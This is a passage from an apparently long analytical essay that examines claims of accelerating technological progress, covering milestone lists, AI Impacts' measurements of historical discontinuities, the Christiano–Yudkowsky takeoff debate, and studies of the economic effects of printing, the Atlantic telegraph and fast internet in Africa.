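The way people divide up the past can also distort a list, even when they haven't forgotten any events. Modis sorted his dates into periods that grow longer the further back they go, a choice he says became obvious after he tried plotting the dates in other ways. If a compiler picks one event from between ten and a hundred years ago, one from between a hundred and a thousand years ago, and so on, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present whatever happened in history. Many people who summarise the past do something like this unintentionally. Sagan's calendar compresses the history of the universe into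 one year, and Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to list events to suit the calendar's divisions.

The curve's shape also depends on where the list begins. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a decelerating pattern in the first few billion years of the universe. A list that emphasized the formation of atoms and galaxies over life on Earth could therefore produce a curve that slows down.

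The assumption of equal importance is harder to defend. Modis argues that if a list contains only the greatest events, the differences in their importance are small compared with the average. Random differences would do little harm, but a trend in importance could mislead. People have had five thousand years to see the consequences of writing and about twenty to see those of social media, so a compiler has to guess how much social media will matter. If compilers overestimate recent events, they will include ones that are less important than the older entries, and the list will show acceleration where there is none.

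The assumption also has the odd result that later events change the importance of earlier ones. When AI arrived in 2023 rather than 2033, the complexity added by the internet rose by about a third, because the gap between the two was 28 years instead of 38.

Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine doubts that people can recognise a great transition while they are living through it. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium that he reposted twenty years later, he imagines one of the first speakers trying to convince friends around a campfire that they are talking. The friends don't see why it matters. Modis disagrees and says that people recognised most milestones at once, giving the internet and AI as examples. Both could be right about different cases. Speech probably developed over thousands of years, while ChatGPT was famous within weeks. But if Kelly is right even sometimes,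 someone compiling a list of milestones in 2022 could not know that nothing important had happened since 1995.

### Korotayev's reanalysis

Modis and Panov made very different lists and got the same curve, which is the best reply to the charge that lists are subjective. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about these calculations until he compared Panov's list with the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used. The two compilers had no source in common, since Modis used Western works and Panov relied mostly on Russian ones. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

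Korotayev turned each gap into a rate. A gap of 100 years, for example, is a rate of one hundredth of a milestone a year. The Modis-Kurzweil list then gives

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years at the time of Christ and one per century around 1829. Put another way, each new milestone arrives about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, with 1.886 on top and an end date of 2027. Both account for 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

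The pattern in the milestones is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. Korotayev finds that puzzling, because a few pages after the milestone chart, Kurzweil's book explains mathematical singularities with a graph of almost the same function.

The agreement is less remarkable than it looks. The rates on these lists range over a factor of about a hundred million, so an error of a factor of two hardly lowers the 99.9%. Both compilers worked shortly after 2000. If each tended to spread his events evenly across timescales of billions, millions, thousands and hundreds of years, each would get a hyperbola that ends not long after the time of writing. Using different sources would not prevent this if all their authors shared the same habit, although it does protect against one author's mistakes.

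The end date is also quite uncertain. Events millions of years ago fit equally well whether the curve ends in 2004 or 2045, so the date depends on the last few entries. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list by another method. Korotayev warns against reading too much into the match between his end dates and von Foerster's date for infinite population.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin showing that, during human history, world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor, about 2.7. Kremer's model predicts this similarity. The ancient population figures are poor, but they come from a different kind of evidence than the lists of milestones.

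Korotayev thinks 2029, the end date of the milestone curve, marks roughly when a long acceleration gives way to a slowdown, rather than a singularity. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. He compares the curve with world population, which stopped following its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the end date.

The formula can be checked against the years since its publication. It predicts milestones in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, counting from the internet in 1995. Modis counts only one in that period. By his count, milestones have come more slowly than the hyperbola predicts, as Korotayev expected. Someone who thinks AI has brought several separate revolutions since 2020 would disagree, and neither list has a rule for deciding how many milestones to count for AI.

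### Whether the explosion is always about to happen

Kurzweil's countdown chart stops about thirty years before he published it. Kevin Drum, a blogger who admired Kurzweil's book in some ways, extended the line to the month before he wrote Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). On the extended chart, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kelly objects more generally that the singularity is "always near" on such a chart, whenever it is drawn. The chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps lead from a thousand years ago to a hundred, then to ten, then to one. The scale never reaches the present, and the line always seems to be heading for an explosion there. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart around 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. He says the same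 of an exponential curve on an ordinary scale, which looks nearly vertical wherever the drawing ends.

He is right about the chart and about exponential growth, but a hyperbola has a built-in end date. Modis's 2022 list shows what date someone in 1800 might have found. The gaps between its milestones from writing to the Industrial Revolution are 2,470, 997, 901 and 316 years, so they roughly halve each time on average. If the gaps had kept halving, the milestones would have converged on a date near the end of the twenty-first century, about three hundred years after Franklin.

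This answer to Kelly works only if a chart-maker in 1800 would have chosen the same milestones as Modis. People at the time were excited about the hot-air balloon, which first carried passengers in 1783, and smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner tested in 1796. With both on the list, the last gaps would have been six and thirteen years, and the end date would have been very close to 1800.

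## Measured jumps in past technologies

A milestone list shows when something was invented, but not how much it improved on what came before. AI Impacts, the group that cleaned up the collection of AI forecasts, tried to measure this improvement for individual technologies to learn how likely a sudden leap in AI is. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that a leap on the way to human-level AI would make it more likely that one group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that events surprise the world.

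### Counting progress in years

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

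The size of a jump therefore depends on both how good the new machine is and how fast the technology was improving before it. If the technology had been improving by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would represent ten years of progress, and the jump would be only five years. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years and classes jumps of at least a hundred years as large. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero, because the technology has only caught up with its earlier trend.

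Measuring a jump requires deciding what the earlier rate of progress was. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers usually treated past progress as linear or exponential and seldom looked for a curve that fitted better. Many old records are also so sparse or erratic that a new point far from the line is unsurprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump broke clearly from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

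### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, 20 of which contained at least one jump of more than ten years. It counts 88 such jumps but classes only 20 as robust. It also describes each of the ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
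| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
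| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Grace has a good explanation for the one made by plane. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner a few years later. Planes then improved steadily, but they couldn't compete with liners until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919, when one did, planes were about four times as fast as liners, so the crossing record jumped even though planes had improved gradually.

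The *Great Eastern* is a less certain case. The largest ships of the Royal Navy had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve instead of an exponential, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes then stopped following the hyperbola, as world population later stopped following von Foerster's. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

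Even in trends the researchers chose because they looked jumpy, only about 14% of all progress came from robust jumps of more than a century. Sharp changes in the growth rate were at least as common. Grace found them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, more fast progress is likely after a jump, but progress can also stop. After the Egyptians' spurt of pyramid building, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

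### Telegraph, fibre, press and program

The two telegraph cables are the only items on the list that carried information. Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares how fast each system could deliver 140 characters. The first cable was 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend, largely because ships had been getting faster so slowly. The researchers expected a jump in such a narrow measure, since it leaves out systems that worked only on land, such as chains of semaphore towers.

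A broader measure of telecommunications has no such jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the information a line can carry each second by the distance it can carry it, for systems from 1840 to 2015. The series starts with the telegraph, so it can't show whether the telegraph itself was a jump. Optical fibre is the most likely later candidate. It was 27 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend, but AI Impacts preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and found no jump of more than ten years relative to that curve.

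Kurzweil claims that technology in general follows the same shape. The trend was already accelerating, so the absence of a jump here is not evidence of steady growth. AI Impacts has warned since 2023 that the page contains uncorrected errors, though it doubts that they affect the conclusion. It also found no jump in the capacity of Atlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, a period that includes the whole rise of the internet. Capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, probably because of the dot-com boom, and then stagnated for about fifteen years.

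The printing press is harder to judge. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses historians' estimates of how many books, handwritten or printed, Western Europe produced in the hundred years before each date. The estimates show jumps of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Gutenberg invented his press around 1440 (the page's summary wrongly gives 1492), so printing can explain only the last two, and the jump in 1500 is not much larger than the one in 900. Because the estimates up to 1500 are a century apart, a figure a hundred years ahead of trend may mean only that one estimate is somewhat too high.

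European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Growth per century therefore rose from about twofold to about fivefold.

The researchers would have preferred to count pages per worker per hour. The press probably increased that number enormously, since by one estimate the labour cost of a book fell by a factor of 341. But they found no such figures for the centuries before Gutenberg, so they had no earlier trend from which to calculate a jump. English book prices fell sharply after the press, but they seem to have fallen about as sharply when paper replaced parchment. The price series includes only 32 quotations from before 1450.

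The two AI cases show no jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was four years and came partly from faster test computers. Deep Blue's widely reported victory over Kasparov in 1997 came in the middle of this steady climb.

AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-labelling competition in 2012 and did much to persuade AI researchers to adopt neural networks. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team got at least a quarter wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal.

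The test was nearly impossible to pass on the plain error rate. The competition was only two years old, and the lowest error rate had fallen from 28.2% in the first year to 25.8% in the second. At that pace, even a program that made no mistakes would have been slightly less than ten years ahead of the trend.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technological jumps, partly by offering a reward, and studied those that seemed promising and had usable data. It found a robust jump of more than a century's progress in 32% of the trends it studied. Because it selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, this share is at most a loose upper limit for technology in general.

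The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged 19 discontinuous, 13 possibly so and 18 probably not. He rated the jump "big" for 12 of the 50 (24%), including printing, radio, aviation, nuclear weapons and the transistor. He rated television's jump "medium" and thought the telephone had probably not been a jump.

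His sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgements are looser. He includes the transistor because of a type invented in 1959 that later made modern computer chips possible, yet the price of computing fell at much the same rate before and after 1959. He includes petroleum because people began to use far more of it around 1850. But use of any product slightly better than its rival could rise like that, without heating or lighting suddenly becoming much cheaper.

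Sempere guessed that only a third of his big jumps would survive a more thorough investigation, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. He also counted by technology, and each technology has many measurable traits and therefore many chances to jump, while AI Impacts counted each trend separately.

Both samples are evidence against the view that large jumps almost never happen. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a jump at a particular moment, because a technology counts if it jumped at any point in its history. Both studies estimate the chance of a large, robust jump at roughly 0.1% a year, or about 1% per decade. On that base rate alone, AI is unlikely to jump just as it reaches human level, so anyone who expects it to needs a reason specific to AI.

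### Which measure matters

Some critics consider studies like these almost useless, because anyone who searches long enough can find a measure on which an upheaval looks smooth. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve in early 2020, and the pandemic still surprised most governments. European ships improved gradually over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

Fitting the right curve to earlier data can make some jumps disappear, as it does for the *Great Eastern* and optical fibre, but not all of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, and no sensible curve through the earlier figures reaches that value.

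It is just as easy to invent a measure that jumps. One example, which AI Impacts says it would not use, is weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap shop. The best protection against both tricks is to choose the measure before looking at the data, for a reason related to the question.

Sensible measures can give conflicting results. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that publishers and authors have released more books since language models appeared, while average quality has declined. Yet the 200th-best new book in a category each month has improved, because there are more books to choose from.

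Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which measure to use for AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander explains that Christiano uses world output, which he expects to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse but still useful version of an invention earlier.

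Yudkowsky replies that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, but not to those living through it. Alexander illustrates this with a machine whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

The measurements give each of them some support. Christiano argues that sudden jumps occur mostly in traits that nobody is trying to improve, whereas AI companies will try very hard to make their products useful. The Paris Gun fits this well. The German army wanted to hit Paris from 120 kilometres away, and the altitude the shells reached, about 42 kilometres, was a by-product. More generally, AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in product features such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 in measures close to a product's purpose, though the second figure comes from just six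 trends.

Chess supports Yudkowsky, since computers' ratings rose steadily but still shocked the public when they passed the best human player's. The atomic bomb also supports him, even when progress is measured by value for money. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, but they allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

A smooth trend can still give warning if people know which threshold matters. Grace points out that a ballistic missile must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean, and that this speed was far higher than any plane's. Someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that the transatlantic speed record would leap as soon as a rocket had the range. With AI, people can plot many trends but disagree about which level of ability would be transformative.

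Alexander warns that arguments from precedent easily turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different example. Christiano cites ships and chess programs, and Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers. The ships and the Wright brothers are weaker examples than they sound. The *Great Eastern* is one of the ten large jumps unless one accepts the hyperbola, and the Wright brothers' plane was no faster than an ocean liner and at first flew only a few hundred feet.

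### Why the cable was not a jump in the economy

The 1858 cable was one of the largest jumps on the list, but it could carry very little. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took about 16 hours to send. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) adds that Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, and that after only 400 messages an engineer ruined the insulation by raising the voltage.

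The cable lasted about six weeks. If it had run day and night at the speeds of those two messages, it would have carried between 6,000 and 15,000 words in that time, far less than a novel. For the next eight years, messages went by ship again. A chart of record speeds doesn't show this setback, because it keeps each record even after the machine that set it has failed.

The 1866 cable kept working and, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*, carried six to eight words a minute. American Heritage's *time machine 65* puts the price at five to ten dollars a word. The 140-character message in AI Impacts' comparison is about 25 words, so it would have cost $125 to $250. At that price the cable was useful mainly to businesses with urgent news, such as cotton merchants, whose cotton still crossed the ocean by ship.

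The direct effect of an improvement on the whole economy depends on how much people spend on the thing that improves. If sending messages abroad takes up a thousandth of all spending, making it free saves about that share of spending, even if the invention is two thousand years ahead of trend. Larger gains have to come from new uses, which people need time to work out.

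## What printing, the telegraph and the internet did where they arrived first

A jump in speed or output shows how much a technology improved, but not what people gained from it. Wars, harvests and trade can easily hide that gain in national income figures, so many economists compare places that got a technology early with similar places that did not.

Suppose two towns both grow by 10% in one decade, and then a cable reaches one of them. In the next decade the connected town grows by 15% and the other by 12%. Growth rose by 2 points in the town without a cable, perhaps because of good harvests, and the same cause presumably added 2 points in the connected town. The other 3 points of the connected town's 5-point rise are the estimated effect of the cable. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

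The estimate can still be wrong if the cable company chose the town with the better prospects. If people moved from one town to the other, the country gained less than the comparison suggests. The method also misses any benefit that both towns share, such as cheaper goods everywhere. The most convincing studies deal with the first problem by finding a case in which luck or geography decided who got the technology first.

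### Counting books

The simplest evidence on printing is the number of books produced over time. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates Western Europe's output over thirteen centuries. Manuscript production rose from roughly 13,500 in the sixth century to about 5 million in the fifteenth, when printers added about 12.6 million books in under fifty years.

*Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*, from Our World in Data, explains that manuscripts are counted by the copy but printed books by the new title or edition. The number of printed copies therefore depends on the average print run. The British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501 has 27,873 entries, so 12.6 million copies works out at about 450 per entry. Even if the average was only 300, printers produced over 8 million books, more than all the scribes of that century.

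Over the whole period, book output grew by about 1% a year, so printers entered a market that had been expanding for centuries. Buringh and van Zanden think the rise after 1450 probably came from cheaper books and higher literacy. But cheaper books also help people learn to read, which increases demand for books, so a count of books over time can't separate the effect of the press from that of a growing readership.

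### Cities with a press by 1500

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, about one in nine of those in the countries studied. Incomes are unknown for nearly all of them, so Dittmar used population. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually went where trade was doing well.

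Between 1400 and 1500, cities that acquired a press grew no faster than cities without one, after allowing for differences such as size, ports, universities and political institutions. Over the next century they grew about 21% larger than they would have without the press. By 1800 the advantage was about 35%.

Printers may still have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. To rule this out, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450. Casting metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret, and the first printed instructions appeared only in 1540. For the first fifty years, almost everyone who set up a press was a German who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and they tended to stop at the first city where they found a backer and enough customers. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities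 still had no press in 1500.

Each doubling of a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by 1500 by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the following century by about 2%. Before printing, distance from Mainz had made no clear difference to growth. Dividing the 2% by the 4 percentage points gives a rough estimate of how much a press increased a city's growth, and the exact calculation gives 78% more people after a hundred years.

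The 78% estimate is much less certain than the 21%. Its margin of error runs from about 1% to more than 200%. Because the method divides by a small number, it also magnifies any other disadvantage of being far from Mainz. If each doubling of the distance reduced a city's population by just 1% for a reason unrelated to printing, the estimate would fall to about 40%. The shift of European trade from the Mediterranean to the north-west could be such a reason. Dittmar allowed for ports, latitude and longitude, and repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg. None of those distances had a significant effect, which makes a general drift to the north-west a less likely explanation.

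Most of the advantage was in ports. By 1600, port cities with a press were about four times as large as they would have been without one, while inland cities with a press had gained about 10%, too little to distinguish from chance. The factor of four is very uncertain because only 16 of the ports in that comparison had a press, but the pattern has a good explanation. From the 1480s, printers sold many textbooks on commercial arithmetic, which taught merchants to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. The first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. These skills were most useful to people who traded over long distances.

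### Why national income shows nothing

The economist Gregory Clark looked for a rise in productivity across the whole economy after Gutenberg and found none, partly because printing was a tiny industry and partly because its benefits stayed close to the presses. Books were heavy, and damp ruined them. In the late sixteenth century, carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added 20% to their price. Insurance and transport for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. When readers in Strasbourg wanted a book from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer usually reprinted it.

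Clark's result and Dittmar's are compatible because the extra growth in cities with presses was small relative to the continent's population. The cities with presses in Dittmar's simplest comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500. An advantage of 21% by 1600 comes to roughly 700,000 extra people, on a continent with at least 80 million. Even the estimate of 78% gives fewer than 2 million. National figures for that period are far too rough to reveal a difference of 1% or 2%.

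Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. This assumes that cities with presses did not attract migrants who would otherwise have moved to cities without them. If they did, the true share is smaller.

### Eisenstein and Johns on trust in print

Population is a crude measure of the printing press's effects, since the press mainly produced reading matter, and historians have argued more about how it changed knowledge. Elizabeth Eisenstein gave the best-known account in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes made new mistakes each time they copied a text, so texts tended to become less accurate as they spread. A printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different countries could then refer to the same page, compare it with rival works and send in corrections for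 the next edition. In Eisenstein's view, this ability to preserve and improve texts changed scholarship and religion, and helped make modern science possible.

Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work, altered texts without asking and bound corrected sheets together with uncorrected ones, so copies of a single edition, such as Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623, differed. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies. Readers had to decide whether to trust a book's makers. Johns traced how booksellers, authors and bodies such as the Royal Society built that trust over generations, through rules about who could print what and customs for settling disputes.

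The two disagree about whether the press itself made printed books reliable or the people around it did. Johns is persuasive about how unreliable many printed books were, but the fair comparison is with manuscripts rather than modern books. Even a carelessly printed edition gave hundreds of readers nearly the same text to argue about.

The city figures give Johns some support, because the effect of presses varied by place. Before any adjustment for other differences, cities with presses outgrew the rest by about two-thirds in Spain between 1500 and 1600, but by only 2% to 4% in Italy and Germany, and in the Netherlands they fell behind. A difference in trust might also explain why merchants benefited early, since anyone can check an interest table with a pen, but checking a star's reported position takes an observatory.

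### The press and the Reformation

The press had its most visible early effect on religion. Martin Luther published his theses in 1517, and pamphlets in German made him the first best-selling author. According to an estimate that also uses distance from Mainz, cities with at least one press by 1500 were 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect weakened over the century but lasted until 1600.

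That is a very large effect within a single lifetime. But distance from Mainz is harder to interpret here, because many nearby cities were in the Holy Roman Empire, where local rulers and town councils had more freedom to break with Rome than those in Spain or southern Italy. A convincing estimate has to separate the effect of having a press from the effect of that freedom.

The influence seems to have run mainly from printing to religion, at least at the start. Protestants might also have brought presses with them, since they wanted people to read the Bible, but the presses in these comparisons were running before 1501. Dittmar also found no clear sign that German-speaking cities close to Luther's base in Wittenberg were more likely to acquire a press after 1517.

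Printing's religious effect may have cancelled part of its economic one. Printers in Protestant cities produced a lot of propaganda, which didn't teach commercial skills such as bookkeeping and fed a conflict that ended in war. During the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648), the output of German presses fell by about 80%. In Germany, cities with early presses grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1800.

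### Cotton prices and the Atlantic cable

The telegraph allows a much cleaner test, because economists know almost to the hour when it arrived. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) studied the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool from July 1865 to July 1867, a year on either side of the first lasting Atlantic cable. Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Newspapers in both ports printed its price every working day and recorded when each piece of foreign news arrived, so Steinwender could reconstruct what the merchants knew on a given day.

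Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, New York merchants bought cotton based on news from Liverpool that was about ten days old. On September 30, 1865, for example, demand from the mills jumped, and the Liverpool price rose 12% within two days. The steamship that reached New York on October 2 carried prices from September 23. The New York price and the amount of cotton shipped rose only after news of the jump arrived on October 9.

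| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news from Liverpool | 10 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Average price gap between the ports | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The price gap shrank by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how widely it swung from day to day, fell by 93%. Exports rose by 37%.

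The narrowing of the average gap is the weaker of the two price results. Cotton was getting cheaper in both ports, so as a share of the New York price, the gap narrowed only from about 16% to 14%. Steinwender measures the gap in pence because most shipping costs depended on weight rather than price. The fall in the variance is about as large by either measure.

A comparison of two years could also reflect other changes between them, and the American Civil War had ended only three months before the first year began. But nobody could have timed the cable to suit the market, because it was the fifth attempt in almost ten years and the speed of laying it depended on the weather. Steinwender also found the same pattern on a smaller scale within each year. When storms delayed the steamships, or the cable broke for a few days, the price gap varied more. Each extra day of delay raised its variance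 by about 23%. New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price that merchants there could have known and did not respond to more recent ones that had not yet reached them, a pattern that the end of a war would not produce.

The overall gain was worth about 8% of the value of cotton exports, with a margin of error from 4% to 13%. About three-quarters of it came from sending cotton in the weeks when the mills needed it most, and the rest from the increase in trade. If the other cotton ports gained as much as New York did, the total was about 3% of all American exports. Exports were then less than a tenth of the American economy, so the gain was less than a third of 1% of national output. That is small for an invention that AI Impacts placed more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the gain arrived within a year.

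From about 1868, merchants also used the telegraph to sell cotton for future delivery across the Atlantic, and Liverpool's merchants could keep less of it in their warehouses. Other goods seem to have followed the same pattern as cotton. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) cite a study of wheat that found the price difference between Chicago and Liverpool shrinking to the cost of transport after 1866. The wheat evidence is less precise because the price series has a 15-year gap around the cable's arrival. They also cite a study finding that the cable laid between Britain and India in 1870 could explain about a quarter of the fall in price differences between the two countries from 1815 to 1913.

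### Fast internet in Africa

Ten undersea internet cables reached the coasts of Africa between 2009 and 2012. Until then most of the continent had relied on older cables and satellites, so the new ones provide a test similar to the one the telegraph provided. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) compared places very close to a fibre-optic line on land with places somewhat further away, before and after a cable reached their country.

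The share of people with a job rose substantially in all three employment surveys, by 4.6 percentage points in one, 7.7 in another and 2.2 in the third, which covered South Africa. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, and few seemed to have moved from neighbouring places. Satellite data also showed that connected areas had 2% to 3% more light at night, which economists often treat as a sign of economic activity.

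These results have not held up well. Sangnier reran the calculations for the Institute for Replication and, after correcting small coding errors, reproduced most of the results, but not an important part of the evidence that employment shifted between kinds of jobs. David Roodman (2024), who built the random model of world output, raised a more basic problem when he questioned how Hjort and Poulsen decided which places had fast internet.

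They had counted a place as connected if it lay within about 560 metres of a fibre line, and used places up to about 11 kilometres away for comparison. But most Africans get broadband from phone masts, which reach much further. In 2012 the continent had 51 million wireless subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. Some people near a line also had no way to connect to it. In one of the surveys, the places counted as connected had worse mobile internet coverage in 2014 than the comparison places.

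Roodman therefore drew wider zones that matched the coverage maps better.

| Version of the analysis | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 points |
| With corrected data and locations | 2.6 points |
| With zones that better match real coverage | 0.4 or 0.5 points |

The last estimates have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 2 points, which would still matter a great deal to a poor country. The extra light at night seems to come mainly from a change of satellites between 2009 and 2010. The original evidence therefore no longer shows that fast internet created jobs, though it may have.

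Later research uses better measures of who is connected. *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025) reviews 153 studies and concludes that the internet has had sizable economic effects in many places, though not in all. One of the studies covers the spread of 3G, the first widely used fast mobile internet, across 14 low- and middle-income countries. Phone companies expanded 3G more slowly in areas with a lot of lightning, so the study uses lightning to separate the effect of 3G from other causes, as research on printing uses distance from Mainz. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people with coverage raised employment by 2.1 percentage points.

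Taken literally, that means bringing 3G to everyone in a country without it would raise employment by 21 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Areas with frequent storms probably also differ from others in climate and farming, and the method would magnify the effect of those differences, as it does for distance from Mainz. A more modest estimate, for Brazil, is that broadband raised wages by an average of 2.2%.

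The best-designed study in the review is an experiment in the rural Philippines, where researchers randomly chose which places would get a phone mast. People in the chosen places gained a lot, especially the self-employed and those who moved away for work. Because the choice was random, the villages' prospects can't explain the gains. But the masts brought ordinary phone calls as well as the internet, and a first telephone may be worth more to a remote village than a faster connection is to a city.

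### Speed, size and reach

| | Printing press | Atlantic cable | Fast internet in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | City populations 21% to 78% larger | Price gap 35% smaller, exports 37% larger | Employment 0.4 to 3.6 points higher |
| Time between measurements | 100 years | 1 year | About 4 to 9 years in the surveys of several countries |
| Reach | 205 cities after 50 years | Cotton merchants in two ports at once | 36% of Africans online in 2025 |

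The three effects are in different units, so the table can't be used to rank them by size. The times are not strictly comparable either, because the population figures for the sixteenth century are a hundred years apart and the press may have begun to have an effect well before 1600.

Even so, the cable clearly worked fastest, because everything else was already in place. New York and Liverpool had cotton exchanges, ships and experienced merchants, and lacked only fresh news. Few people had to pay for the news, because each exchange had a newsroom where merchants could read the latest telegrams for free. Printers had to create much more of their own market. A printer needed equipment that cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, and buyers of a bookkeeping manual had to learn bookkeeping before they gained anything from it.

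The internet has spread faster than steam or electricity, and according to Hjort and Tian it will reach nearly all its eventual users about three times as fast. But people don't always use the internet where it is available. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts the share of people online in 2025 at 74% worldwide and 36% in Africa, and cites a finding that 60% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within range of mobile internet but don't use it. Many can't afford it or lack a suitable phone or the skills. Growth in much of the developing world sped up in the 1980s and 1990s, before many people there were online, so the timing doesn't suggest that the internet set off poor countries' recent growth.

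None of the three comparisons shows a self-reinforcing gain. The cable narrowed a price gap, which left little room for further gains. Among the 202 cities with the most complete records, those that adopted printing early had an advantage of about 40% in the sixteenth century. The estimated advantage was 14% in the seventeenth century and 21% in the eighteenth, both too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

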